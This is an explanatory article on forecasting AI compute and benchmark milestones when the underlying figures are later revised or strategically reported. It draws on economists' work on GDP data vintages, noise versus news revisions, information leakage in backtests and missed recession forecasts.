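# Forecasting AI capability and compute milestones from revised and strategically reported data

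## What revised and strategically reported data are

On 17 January 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that Colossus 2, his company xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, was running as the world's first gigawatt AI training cluster. Two days later, the research group Epoch AI replied that the site lacked the cooling to run its chips at full power and would probably not reach a gigawatt until May. Epoch used satellite images to estimate the working cooling capacity at about 350 megawatts, according to the Ukrainian technology outlet ITC.ua in *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026).

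Many forecasts of AI progress predict a date, such as the month in which a data centre passes a certain capacity or the year in which a model passes a certain score on a test. Publishers often correct the figures behind these forecasts, sometimes long after the forecast is made, and many of the publishers are companies with a stake in how the figures look. Economists have studied revisions for decades, because statistical offices publish figures for national output within weeks and then revise them for years. Croushore (2010), in *Forecasting with Real-Time Data Vintages*, reviews that work and reports that economists usually forecast much worse with the figures available at the time than with the corrected ones.

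### What the figures measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A developer or an outside tester runs a model on the tasks and reports a score, often the percentage the model got right, which people use to compare models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats the score as an observation that a model, a test and a procedure produce together on a given date. The procedure includes the prompts and tools, the amount of computation the model may use to answer, and the judge, which may be a language model. A tester can raise a model's score by allowing it more computation, without changing the model.

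Data centres are usually compared by electrical capacity, which can be counted as IT power or facility power. IT power is the capacity available to servers, network equipment and storage. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and other overhead. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates peak facility power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for the big cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for everyone else. The 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks total 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, or 19.6 gigawatts of facility power. Either figure can be operational, meaning what a site can draw today, or planned, meaning what it will be able to draw when finished. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with a current capacity of zero and a projected capacity of 2 gigawatts, due at the end of 2028. Actual consumption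 averages 60 to 80% of operational capacity.

### The parts of a milestone forecast

A milestone forecast predicts the date on which a measured quantity will cross a stated threshold. It also needs a model of how the quantity changes and a resolution, which is the rule, the source and the version of the data that someone will later use to judge the forecast. Suppose a site has 400 megawatts of IT power in January and has been adding 50 megawatts a month. At that pace, it will take twelve months to add the 600 megawatts needed to reach a threshold of 1,000, so the forecast is next January. Under the resolution rule, the milestone is reached in the first month for which a named public database shows 1,000 megawatts or more.

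Later corrections can change every part of this calculation. Suppose the database's owners find that they misread the January images and lower the starting figure to 340 megawatts. The remaining 660 megawatts now take a little over thirteen months, although nothing at the site has changed. Or suppose the January figure stands but the owners raise their figures for the previous autumn. Then the site has been growing more slowly than it seemed, say at 40 megawatts a month, and the wait becomes fifteen months. A wrong pace is the more dangerous mistake because the error it causes grows with the distance to the threshold. With a threshold of 2,000 megawatts, the forecast would still be off by only 1.2 months because of the wrong starting figure, but by eight months because of the wrong pace.

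Revising a test can change how hard a fixed threshold is to reach. If some of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly may still score below 95%. Once the publisher corrects the keys, 95% is easier to reach.

The resolution rule fails if it doesn't specify which version of the data to use. The database might first show 1,010 megawatts for next January and, six months later, 960 megawatts for the same month, making the forecast right by one version and wrong by the other. Croushore lists versions that economists can treat as the actual outcome: the first release, a release after at least one yearly revision, the last release before a change of method, or the version in the database when the researcher opens it. He considers the newest figures a poor choice when they use definitions that forecasters could not have known about.

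### Vintages and revisions

A vintage is a data series as it stood on a given date. The real-time data for a forecast are the vintages the forecaster could see when making it. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, collected vintages of American economic data back to November 1965, so that a researcher can load the figures as they stood on, say, 15 August 1968. The collecting had taken eight years by the time they published, partly because old publications did not always say when a correction had come out. Checking an old AI forecast against a web page that its owner overwrites involves the same kind of work.

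A revision is a change to a figure already published for a past date, not new progress since then. The table gives inflation-adjusted total spending in the British economy for the last quarter of 1989. The figures come from a Bank of England database that Croushore uses as his example.

| Vintage | Figure for the last quarter of 1989 | Revision since the previous vintage |
|---|---|---|
| February 1990 | 103,500 | – |
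| May 1990 | 103,319 | −181 |
| August 1990 | 104,000 | +681 |

The quarter had ended before the first of these figures appeared, so the changes between them are all revision, not growth. Comparing figures from different vintages mixes revision with growth. The May 1990 vintage has 103,797 for the first quarter of 1990, which is 0.46% above the previous quarter's figure in the same vintage but only 0.29% above the February figure. A chart that joins an old model's score on the original test to a new model's score on the corrected test contains the same error.

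Much larger jumps can mean very little. By January 2009 the series had 205,279 for that same quarter of 1989, but not because statisticians had found that they had missed half of the economy's output. Croushore attributes a similar jump in the figure for early 1970 mainly to a new base year, the year whose prices are used to adjust for inflation.

Economists divide revisions into noise and news. A revision is noise when it removes measurement error from the first figure. If an unsteady kitchen scale gives a surprisingly high weight for a bag of flour, the next reading is likely to be lower, because part of the surprise was probably the scale's error. Forecasters should discount surprising first figures of this kind. A revision is news when it adds information that was unavailable at first. A household that estimates its yearly heating bill in June, using everything it knows, will raise the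 estimate after a cold December, but it couldn't have known the direction of the change in June. Forecasters have no reason to discount a first figure like this and can only allow for a wider range of outcomes.

Whether a publisher's revisions are noise or news depends on how it produces its first figures. An office that reports whatever its incomplete sample shows will publish noisy first figures. If it combines the sample with all its other information into a best estimate, only news will change that estimate later. A fixed procedure is easier to defend because, as Croushore points out, a best estimate takes judgement, and government statisticians know that judgement is open to political influence. Some series mix the two, and economists sort them by testing whether the first figures help to predict the revisions.

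### Why a published AI figure changes

A published AI figure may later change because of measurement error, a change in the instrument, definition or unit, or a choice by whoever reported it. These causes can look the same on a chart, but they need very different remedies.

Measurement error is large for data centres because outsiders can seldom read the electricity meter. Epoch AI counts the cooling units on satellite images, estimates how much heat each can remove, and infers the IT power from the total. Where it knows the number and type of chips, it multiplies the number by the server power per chip, a method it trusts more. According to Epoch's *Methodology*, the true value lies within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate about 80% of the time. For an entry of 1,000 megawatts, that range is roughly 700 to 1,400. If capacity doubles every six months, a figure 1.4 times too high brings the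 forecast date forward by about three months. Epoch also reports that its staff mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and their model returned 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Benchmarks themselves often change. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, has a successor called MMLU-Pro, which has a different selection of questions, different answer options and heavier demands on reasoning. Scoring can change too. Costa cites work in which the same stored answers received different scores after the researchers replaced the language model that judged them. To continue a trend across a change like this, a forecaster needs models with scores on both versions. Costa had six such models for the two MMLU tests. He calculated that with so few models he could reliably detect only a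 large distortion, of around 25% in the slope that links old scores to new ones.

Definitions and units also change, even when the original measurements were sound. In 1992 the headline measure of American output switched from GNP, which counts what a country's residents and companies produce anywhere, to GDP, which counts production inside its borders. Croushore and Stark warn that the gap between the two measures keeps the same sign, so it does not average out. Data centre capacity has also been reported in different units. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast when sites would pass a gigawatt of facility power, which it put at typically 1.3 times IT power. Epoch's November 2026 ranking uses IT power instead. At that ratio, a site with 800 megawatts of IT power has 1,040 megawatts of facility power, so it passes a gigawatt only on the 2025 measure. A conversion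 factor corrects most of this difference, provided the publisher states the unit.

Strategic reporting means choosing what to publish, when, or in which unit because of its effect on the audience. It does not require a false statement. A developer can test a model with several sets of tools and publish only the best result. A builder can announce planned capacity and omit the operational figure. Companies also define "operational" differently. Epoch AI notes that some date it from the first power draw and others from the day the first computing clusters come online. Developers can also choose to publish nothing. In Costa's sample of 62 AI systems, 19 of the 27 closed ones (those whose developers keep the model itself private) have no estimate of training computation, including every closed release from 2026. Collecting more figures helps average out random measurement errors, but it does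 not correct the bias from reporting choices that all lean the same way.

### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

How much weight a company's figure deserves depends partly on what happens if it is false. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for a claim that takes no money or effort to make and carries no penalty if false. A builder who tells a customer that the kitchen will be done by Friday, with no contract behind the date, is engaging in cheap talk. He may well be right, and he knows the job better than the customer does, but he could say the same if he expected to need another month. Verifiable disclosure is a claim that outsiders can check, or that carries legal liability if false. A used-car seller who lets the buyer's mechanic inspect the car is offering verifiable disclosure.

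The same people can describe the same building in both social media posts and regulatory filings. The sources for Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) include Musk's posts on X and the S-1 filing of his company SpaceX. An S-1 is the document a company submits to the American securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public, and false statements in it carry legal liability.

Whether a claim can be verified also depends on what outsiders can see. A data center's large cooling units usually stand outdoors or on the roof, so outsiders can use satellite images to test a company's claim about capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as an independent check where analysts cannot rely on company publications alone. Outsiders have no equivalent way to check a benchmark score that a developer measured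 on its own unreleased model.

Building permits are harder to classify. Companies have to file them, and Epoch AI ranks them among the most reliable sources on future plans. But a permit lets an outsider verify only the plan. The schedule may still slip, and the site may shrink or grow, even if no one made a false statement.

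## GDP: forecasting from figures that are later revised

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, before it has all the data. Clements and Galvão (2019), in *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting*, explain that the BEA extrapolates about a quarter of the components from trends. The BEA issues two more estimates at monthly intervals, and the extrapolated share falls to 13% by the second of these. Three yearly rounds of revision follow. Every few years, a benchmark revision also introduces new data, definitions and methods.

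In the second quarter of 2014, official figures showed that the American economy had grown very slightly in the first three months of the year. One quarter later, the revised figures showed that it had shrunk at an annual rate of 2.1%.

| Vintage | Output in the last quarter of 2013 | Output in the first quarter of 2014 | Growth at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2014 | 15,942.3 | 15,946.6 | +0.1% |
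| Third quarter of 2014 | 15,916.2 | 15,831.7 | −2.1% |
| First quarter of 2015 | 15,916.2 | 15,831.7 | −2.1% |

The levels, in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars, come from a table in Clements and Galvão, and each growth rate is calculated from the two levels in its row. The two monthly updates and that summer's yearly revision came between the first two vintages. Together they lowered the levels for both quarters, the later one by more.

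Revisions can move a figure further from its final value. Croushore (2005), in *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data*, follows the growth rate for the first quarter of 1977 through 108 vintages. It started at 5.2% in May 1977, reached 9.6% in vintages from 1981 and 1982, and fell to 4.9% by 2004. Someone who waited four years for a better figure than the first would have ended up much further from the 2004 value.

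### How economists came to keep vintages

In *News or Noise?* (1986), Mankiw and Shapiro asked what kind of errors the early output figures contained. The errors were large. They calculated that a reader who saw a preliminary estimate of zero growth could be 80% confident only that the final figure would lie between −2.8% and +2.8% at an annual rate. *The Nature of GNP Revisions*, a 1987 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, puts the average size of a revision at 1.6 percentage points for 1974 to 1984, when growth averaged 2.9%. Some early estimates had the wrong sign. Yet Mankiw and Shapiro could not forecast the revisions, and they concluded that the BEA was already using its available information efficiently.

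Such a study needs the old figures as well as the new ones, and for a long time each researcher pieced together a private collection. Croushore says he and Stark built their shared data set because economists kept presenting new forecasting models that seemed to beat the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a poll run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The economists had tested their models on figures that had since been revised many times, so the people answering the survey had never seen them.

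Revisions can also change the long-run growth rate of a series. American business investment grew by 5.7% a year from the end of 1989 to the end of 1994 in the November 1995 vintage of the data, but by 2.7% a year in the August 1999 vintage. Croushore and Stark attribute most of the difference to a new way of adjusting for prices, which mattered especially for computers. A forecaster extrapolating for another five years would have expected investment to rise by 32% at the older rate and 14% at the newer one.

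### How far to discount a first figure

The noise model can be written as

first figure = truth + error,

where the error is unrelated to the truth. The news model turns this around:

truth = first figure + surprise,

where the surprise is unrelated to the first figure. In both cases, the revision is the truth minus the first figure, so a single revision can't show which model is right. The difference lies in how revisions behave over many quarters. Jacobs, Sarferaz and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Multivariate Data Revisions*, point out that the published figures vary less as noise disappears but vary more as news arrives. A noisy first figure contains the truth plus an error, so it swings more widely than the truth. A first figure awaiting news swings less widely, because the surprise is still missing from it.

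Suppose that GDP growth averages 2% with a standard deviation of 2 points, that the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the first figure for some quarter is 0%. Under noise, the low figure is probably partly error, so a sensible estimate lies between the average and the first figure:

estimate = 2 + w × (0 − 2),

where w is the weight on the first figure. To find the best w, consider how wrong this kind of estimate will be over many quarters. It misses a fraction 1 − w of the truth's departure from average, and it lets in a fraction w of the measurement error. The two are unrelated, so their variances add up, and the expected squared error is

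(1 − w)² × 4 + w² × 1.

Taking the first figure at face value (w = 1) gives 1, and ignoring it (w = 0) gives 4. The lowest point is where the slope of this expression is zero, which means that 8 × (1 − w) = 2w, so w = 0.8. The expected squared error there is also 0.8. In general,

w = variance of the truth / (variance of the truth + variance of the error),

which here is 4/(4 + 1). The best estimate is 2 + 0.8 × (0 − 2) = 0.4%. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the figure toward the average.

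Under news, the best estimate is 0%, because the statistical office has in effect done the shrinking already.

Choosing the wrong model increases the expected error in both cases. With these numbers, taking a noisy figure at face value gives an expected squared error of 1 instead of 0.8. Shrinking a figure that was already a best estimate gives 1.12 instead of 1, if the surprise also has a standard deviation of 1 point. These increases are modest, but if the measurement error varies as much as the truth, the weight falls to 0.5, and taking the first figure at face value gives twice the expected squared error of shrinking it.

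### Testing for noise and news

Economists test the two models with a pair of regressions. They first regress the revision on the first figure, that is, they fit the line

revision = a + b × first figure.

Under news, b should be zero, because nothing in the first figure helps to predict the revision. They then fit the same line with the later figure on the right-hand side. Under noise, that slope should be zero, because the error is unrelated to the truth. In the example, the slopes would be:

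| | Slope on the first figure | Slope on the later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | −0.2 | 0 |
| News | 0 | 0.25 |

The −0.2 is the weight of 0.8 minus 1. If the first figure is one point higher, the truth is on average only 0.8 points higher, so the revision is 0.2 points lower. If neither slope is zero, the revisions are a mixture. If the data can't rule out zero for either slope, there are probably too few revisions to decide.

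For US output, the evidence favours news, though not by as much as the 1986 result suggests. Kishor and Koenig tested for news in yearly growth from 1965 to 1998 in *VAR Estimation and Forecasting When Data Are Subject to Revision* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper, 2005; journal article, 2012). They regressed the figure published about five years later on the first figure, so news would give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The intercept was 0.562 and the slope 0.891, and they rejected news at the 5% level (P = 0.016). Without 1975, the slope was 0.983 and they could no longer reject news (P = 0.252). The standard error of that slope is 0.051, so a true value of 0.9, meaning modest shrinkage, would also fit the data.

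A series can pass the test and still have predictable revisions, because the regression uses only the first figure, while a forecaster can use anything published on the same day. When Kishor and Koenig added a measure of slack in the economy, such as the unemployment rate, they could partly predict the early revisions to both output and jobs.

Results for one series don't carry over to another, even within one country's official statistics. Clements (2017), in *Assessing macro uncertainty in real-time when data are subject to revision*, tested 25 American series and classified nine as news, seven as noise and nine as neither. According to Croushore, forecasters could have predicted revisions to industrial production, but revisions to payroll employment show no sign of being predictable.

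### From one figure to a stream of releases

The shrinkage formula pulls a figure toward a fixed average. Growth is usually somewhat persistent, so last quarter's growth provides a better starting point. Suppose that half of any departure from the 2% average carries over into the next quarter, and that last quarter's growth was 4%. Before any new figure arrives, the prediction for this quarter is

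2 + 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 3%.

Persistence explains a quarter of the variance of growth (0.5 squared), so 3 of the original variance of 4 remains unexplained. The weight on the first figure becomes 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If the first figure is again 0%, the estimate is 3 + 0.75 × (0 − 3) = 0.75%.

Then a second release shows 1%. Suppose its error has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points and is unrelated to the error in the first release. The forecaster repeats the calculation, using the estimate of 0.75% instead of the prediction. That estimate has a variance of 0.75 and the new error has a variance of 0.25, so the new release gets a weight of 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75. The estimate rises to 0.94%. Half of the difference between the estimate and the average carries over to the next quarter, so the forecast for that quarter rises from 1.4% to 1.5% before any figure for it is released.

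These steps make up a simple state-space model, which has one equation for how a hidden true series moves and another for how each release relates to it. The Kalman filter predicts the hidden value, compares the prediction with each new release, and corrects it by the appropriate weight. Past revisions supply the variances. *A state space approach to extracting the signal from uncertain data*, a 2007 Bank of England paper, first estimates the release equation from the history of revisions and then holds it fixed while estimating the true series.

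In real statistics, unlike in the example, errors in successive releases are often related, and a statistical office may already have filtered its source data before publishing. Kishor and Koenig designed their model to allow for both, and also to remove a mismatch between the data usually used to fit a forecasting model and the data used to make the forecast. Most of a GDP series consists of old figures that the BEA has revised many times, while the last few entries have had little or no revision. A forecaster who fits a model to the latest vintage therefore estimates how each figure depends on earlier ones mainly from heavily revised data, but then applies that estimate to recent figures that have barely been revised.

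Their method treats fresh and revised figures separately. They assume that after enough revisions a figure is a best estimate, so later changes to it are unpredictable. In their yearly data, two revisions were enough. They fit the forecasting equations only to figures that have been revised twice, and use past vintages to estimate separately how fresh figures relate to twice-revised ones. The Kalman filter then uses that relation to estimate what the latest fresh figures will be after two revisions, and the forecast starts from those estimates.

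They tested it on yearly forecasts for 1992 to 2001 and compared them with the figures as they stood in 2003. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

| Treatment of revisions | GDP growth, predicted with the output-to-consumption ratio | GDP growth, predicted with unemployment | Jobs growth, predicted with unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 1.60 | 1.97 | 0.94 |
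| Modelled as pure noise | 1.52 | 1.86 | 1.24 |
| Kishor and Koenig's method | 1.49 | 1.33 | 0.90 |

Forecasts of jobs growth were a third worse when revisions were treated as pure noise than when they were ignored. For GDP, the output-to-consumption ratio looked like the better predictor when revisions were ignored, but unemployment looked better with Kishor and Koenig's method. Each entry is based on only ten forecasts, though, so a difference as small as the one between 1.60 and 1.49 could easily be luck.

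*Modeling data revisions* (Jacobs and van Norden, 2011) combines both types of revision in one model. Each release equals the truth, minus the news that has not yet arrived, plus noise. Later releases contain more of the news and, if the office's measurements improve, less noise. Suppose that in the earlier example news and noise each have a variance of 0.5. The first figure then has a covariance of 3.5 with the truth and a variance of 4, so its weight is 3.5/4 = 0.875. If the first figure is 0%, the best estimate is 0.25%, compared with 0% if revisions were all news and 0.4% if they were all noise.

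Jacobs and van Norden also dropped the assumption that the true value becomes visible after a few revisions, which helps with cases like the 1977 figure that was still being revised years later. *Can GDP measurement be further improved?* (2018), by other researchers, extends the model to two official measures of the same output, one built from spending and one from incomes, to separate news from noise in each. rOpenSci, a project that publishes research software, hosts a package that fits the model, so forecasters no longer have to program it themselves.

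The extra realism requires a lot of data. In the version by Jacobs and colleagues, the number of quantities to estimate for news grows in proportion to the number of releases, but for noise it can grow with the square of the number of releases. Clements and Galvão warn that with many releases, news and noise may be hard to separate with any precision.

### When a simpler remedy is enough

Koenig, Dolmas and Piger proposed a much simpler remedy in 2003, which is to fit the model to figures that were as fresh at the time as the ones the forecast will start from. Suppose that a forecaster in early 2015 wants to predict a quarter's growth from growth in the two quarters before it. The last row of data for fitting the model holds growth in the final quarter of 2014 as first published, next to growth in the two preceding quarters as it stood one vintage earlier. Each earlier row follows the same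 pattern, one quarter further back. In a table with one column per vintage, these figures lie along the diagonals, while the conventional approach uses the last column.

This method needs old vintages but no model of the revisions, because the regression automatically discounts first figures if they are noisy. In the running example, half of any true departure from the average carries over, and a noisy first figure should get a weight of 0.8. If the regression is fitted to enough first figures, its slope will be about 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is right for a forecast that starts from a first figure.

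A simple model is usually sufficient for predicting the next published figure. Clements and Galvão report that more elaborate approaches, including Kishor and Koenig's, did not beat it for US output growth and inflation. They also describe simulations in which the researchers used the elaborate model to generate the data. Even then, that model needed a fairly long history to beat the simple one. A complicated model has more quantities to estimate, and its forecasts may also worsen more when a statistical office changes how it revises its figures.

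Fitting the model to fresh figures sometimes makes little difference. If revisions are pure news and the model uses only the previous quarter, the conventional approach already gives the right coefficients. Clements and Galvão suggest that ignoring revisions does more harm when the history is short, the series is persistent, or the model includes other variables that are also revised. In tests by Clements, fitting to fresh figures reduced the typical error for US output growth by about 5%, but the two approaches were about equally accurate for most other series.

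Forecasters can also use the diagonal method to predict a later release, by fitting the model to that release instead of the first. This becomes less practical for later releases, because predicting a figure after three and a half years of revisions requires dropping the most recent three and a half years from the fitting data. Milestone forecasters often want to know what today's figure will become, and a model of the revisions is better for that. Clements and Galvão found that revised US output growth and inflation were best predicted by a set of regressions that forecasts several releases together, without including a hidden true series.

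### How wide the forecast range should be

Forecasters usually set the width of a prediction interval from a model's errors on past data. Revisions distort those errors. Clements and Galvão report that ordinary intervals for the first published figure are too wide if revisions are news and too narrow if they are noise.

The reason is again the mismatch between old and fresh figures. If revisions are news, the heavily revised figures contain surprises that the first figures lacked. The model's past errors include those surprises, but the next period's first figure won't, so it's easier to predict than the past errors suggest. If revisions are noise, the revised figures have lost most of their measurement error, so the model fits them closely. But the next period's first figure will contain new measurement error, as does the figure the forecast starts from.

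Clements derives the size of the effect for a series in which one revision reveals the truth. The running example shows what his formulas imply. The unpredictable part of true growth has a variance of 3 (under news, this is 2 known at the first release and a surprise of 1), so in both cases an ordinary 80% interval extends about 2.2 points on either side of the forecast. It actually contains the outcome this often:

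| | Outcome taken from the first release | Outcome taken from the revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| News | 86% | 78% |
| Noise | 72% | 78% |

Intervals are too wide only when revisions are news and the forecast is judged against the first release. They are slightly too narrow for the revised figure under both models, because the forecast starts from an imperfect figure. The right width therefore depends on which vintage the forecast is judged against. With longer memory and several rounds of revision, the result for news is less clear, but Clements expects intervals to be too wide for series with moderate persistence.

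He checked this on the 25 American series with forecasts made from 1996 to 2011. For all 16 series that he had classified as news or noise, the conventional estimate of uncertainty differed in the expected direction from the one based on fresh figures. Fitting to fresh figures also brought the share of intervals that contained the first release closer to the intended share, for 20 series with 50% intervals, 21 with 75% intervals and 18 with 90% intervals. The central forecasts improved little, so the main benefit was a more accurate estimate of uncertainty. When he judged the forecasts against fully revised figures, using a version of the method aimed at the third release, the two approaches were about equally good.

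### Backtests and information leakage

A backtest runs a forecasting method on past dates to see how well it would have done. If the backtest uses today's vintage of the data, the method receives information that nobody had at the time. This is called information leakage. The early models that seemed to beat professional forecasters had this advantage.

The US index of leading indicators shows how much leakage from later revisions can exaggerate a method's accuracy. In the September 1974 vintage, the index was mostly rising and gave no sign of the recession that had begun ten months earlier. The Commerce Department later changed how it constructed the index, and the December 1989 vintage shows a clear warning for the same months. Croushore describes other results that weakened or disappeared in real-time data. For example, the money supply helps predict output in the latest data, but it loses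 most of that predictive power in the vintages available at the time.

Revised data do not always produce more accurate forecasts. Croushore reports that, in experiments with Stark, inflation forecasts were more accurate with the latest vintage than with real-time data, but output growth forecasts were not significantly better over the full period. Individual forecasts still varied widely between vintages. When Croushore and Stark applied the same procedure to every vintage, always using data up to the same quarter, their forecasts for the last quarter of 1975 ranged from 4.89% to 10.68%.

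Epidemiologists also forecast from figures that are later revised, because hospitals report late and health agencies correct their counts for weeks. In 2026, Aygün and colleagues published a system in *Nature* that combines language models with a search procedure to write forecasting software. They used it to predict COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories up to three weeks ahead during the 2024/25 season. They compared it with an ensemble run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which combines forecasts from many research teams. Both were graded on the weighted interval score, which penalises a forecast for wide ranges and for outcomes that fall outside them. The new system averaged 25.9 and the ensemble 29.1, an 11% improvement.

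The ensemble made its forecasts during the season from the counts available each week, whereas the new system used the corrected counts. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (August 2026), Bracher and Funk attributed virtually the whole gain to this difference. They obtained the forecasts from the original researchers and sorted them by how much the last count available when each forecast was made had later changed. A relative score below 1 means the new system did better than the ensemble.

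| Later change in the last available count | Share of forecasts | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1 to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5 to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10 to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

The ensemble and the new system were equally good where the counts had hardly changed. The improvement was largest where the ensemble had started from the worst data. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of the total difference, and in those nine the ensemble's average score was 189 and the new system's was 88. The forecasts dated 28 December 2024, during the holidays, when reporting is especially unreliable, accounted for 28% of it.

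Bracher and Funk re-sorted existing forecasts rather than rerunning the system on the old counts. The weeks with large corrections may also have been the hardest to forecast, which could make a better method's advantage larger. But that probably doesn't explain why the advantage vanished exactly where the counts had barely changed.

The surest way to prevent leakage is to submit forecasts before the outcome is known, as the system's developers did in the 2025/26 season. A revised version ranked first on the leaderboards for all three diseases it covered. This version combined several models instead of selecting one, so its real-time results can't establish how the earlier version would have done with the counts available in 2024.

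## Recessions: why forecasters miss turning points

Even with accurate figures, a forecaster who extends the current trend will be wrong when the trend changes. Economists have studied this problem mainly through recessions. A single country has too few recessions for reliable statistics, as the San Francisco Fed (2002) pointed out, so researchers pool data from many countries.

Loungani (2001) examined private economists' growth forecasts, collected in the publication Consensus Forecasts, for industrialised and developing countries from 1989 to 1998. He called the record of failure to predict recessions "virtually unblemished". Forecasts from international organisations such as the IMF were very similar to the private ones.

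### How late and how mild the forecasts were

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. An and colleagues defined a recession as any year in which a country's output fell, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or 12%. The survey they used contains up to 24 monthly forecasts for each year's growth, starting in January of the year before. They counted a recession as missed if the average forecast across forecasters was above zero.

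| Date of the forecast | Recessions predicted, out of 153 | False alarms, in 1,153 other years | Average overestimate of growth in recession years, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.85 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.82 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.01 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.41 |

The average forecaster still expected growth in 35 of the 153 recessions nine months into the recession year. Part of the delay comes from early data that statisticians later revise downward. The IMF's forecasts were about as late, and those made in April of the year before missed 147 of the recessions.

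An and colleagues' sample may even overstate the IMF's accuracy. By the spring of the recession year, the IMF had predicted just over half of the downturns in that sample, but fewer than a quarter of those in a count reported by BNN Bloomberg (2019), which includes countries as small as Nauru.

The 153 recessions are not independent tests, because 40 of them happened in 2009. The five earliest correct predictions were all for 2008 or later. Greece was in recession for six consecutive years in that period, so some of the five may have been predictions that a recession would continue, not that one would start.

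Forecasters have done better with recoveries. Loungani (2002), in *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, found that private forecasters predicted recoveries in industrialised countries reasonably well during the 1990s. Recessions there usually lasted less than a year, so a forecast of growth for the next year was likely to be right. Those forecasts were wrong when a recession lasted longer.

### An upturn that did not come

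The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has produced the UK government's official forecasts since 2010, made a similar assumption about productivity, or output per hour worked. British productivity grew by 2.1% a year from 1998 to 2007 but only 0.6% a year from 2010 to 2019. In 2017 the Chancellor told Parliament that the OBR had assumed a return to about 2% at each of the last 16 budgets and similar events, according to CIPD's *Experts strike back*. City AM (2016) reported that the OBR's 2016 forecast had productivity growth rising from 1.4% that year to 2% in 2019.

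The OBR cut its medium-term forecast for productivity growth by half a percentage point in November 2017. Capital Economics' *Is the OBR too gloomy?* argued that the new forecasts would probably prove too pessimistic. Productivity then grew by 0.4% a year from 2020 to 2024, a period that included the pandemic and an energy crisis. In November 2025 the OBR lowered its medium-term forecast again, from 1.3% to 1.0%, but its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) still shows trend growth rising from 0.3% in 2024 to 1.0% in 2030.

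Chadha (2023), in *The Missing Link Modelling Potential Output at the OBR*, attributes the errors largely to an expectation that growth would return to its average, without a structural analysis of how productivity was changing. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) explains that its central forecast also excludes future shocks by design. This accounts for some of the misses after 2020 but explains those of the previous decade less well. Other British forecasters have shown the same medium-term optimism, according to MNI's summary of the OBR's 2025 evaluation.

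The OBR's latest GDP forecast has a similar shape. In October 2026 the OBR cut its growth forecast for 2027 from 1.6% to 1%, but it expects growth of 1.6% in 2028 and 1.8% in 2029 (LBC, *UK growth forecast slashed to 1% for next year amid Iran war*, 2026).

### Rare events and cautious forecasts

A forecaster can see a serious risk of recession and still sensibly forecast growth. Suppose that output will grow by 3% in a normal year and shrink by 2% in a recession. If p is the probability of a recession, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the weighted average of the two outcomes:

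forecast = (1 − p) × 3 + p × (−2) = 3 − 5p.

The published growth forecast falls below zero only if p, the probability of a recession, is above 60%. A forecaster who raises p from 12% to 40% has become much more worried, but the published forecast only falls from 2.4% to 1%. That fits the pattern in *How Clear is the Crystal Ball?* (Loungani, 2001), where forecasters predicted slowdowns but not recessions.

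Because recessions are rare, it takes strong evidence to raise the probability of one to 60%. Suppose an indicator gives a warning before 80% of recession years and 20% of other years. In 100 years with 12 recessions, it will give about 10 correct warnings and 18 false ones. After a warning, the probability of a recession is therefore only about 35%, and the best forecast is still growth of 1.2%.

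Selecting recession years afterwards also makes forecasters look worse than they are. Forecasting 3.5 for every roll of a fair die minimizes the expected squared error, yet the forecast is 2.5 too high every time the die lands on one. An average overestimate of 4.82 points in recession years therefore doesn't prove bias. Forecasters also can't subtract 4.82 points from next year's forecast to correct it, because nobody knows whether next year will be a recession.

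An and colleagues also studied booms, which they defined as years with growth more than one standard deviation above the country's average, and found that forecasters underestimated growth in those years. Because booms and recessions are both rare, forecasters should underestimate the size of both. But the forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low in December of the boom year, when forecasters had already seen most of the year's data. Rarity alone can't explain such a large error that late in the year, although upward revisions to the data may account for part of it.

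Financial crises can cause recessions and are hard to predict, but this doesn't seem to explain why forecasters miss recessions. An and colleagues got very similar results when they left out the recessions that followed currency or debt crises.

### Slow updating

In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus argued that people take too long to absorb surprises, and that this shows in their forecasts. A forecaster who expects to cut a forecast again next month should make the whole cut now. If forecasters use all their information, earlier revisions should not help to predict later ones. Economists test this by fitting the line

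revision = a + b × previous revision.

A slope of zero is consistent with efficient forecasts. A positive slope means that forecasters tend to revise in the same direction again.

An and colleagues regressed forecast revisions made between April and October on those made between the previous October and April. The slope was 0.35 for private forecasters and 0.21 for the IMF. When private forecasters cut a forecast by one point between October and April, they cut it by about another third of a point, on average, by the next October.

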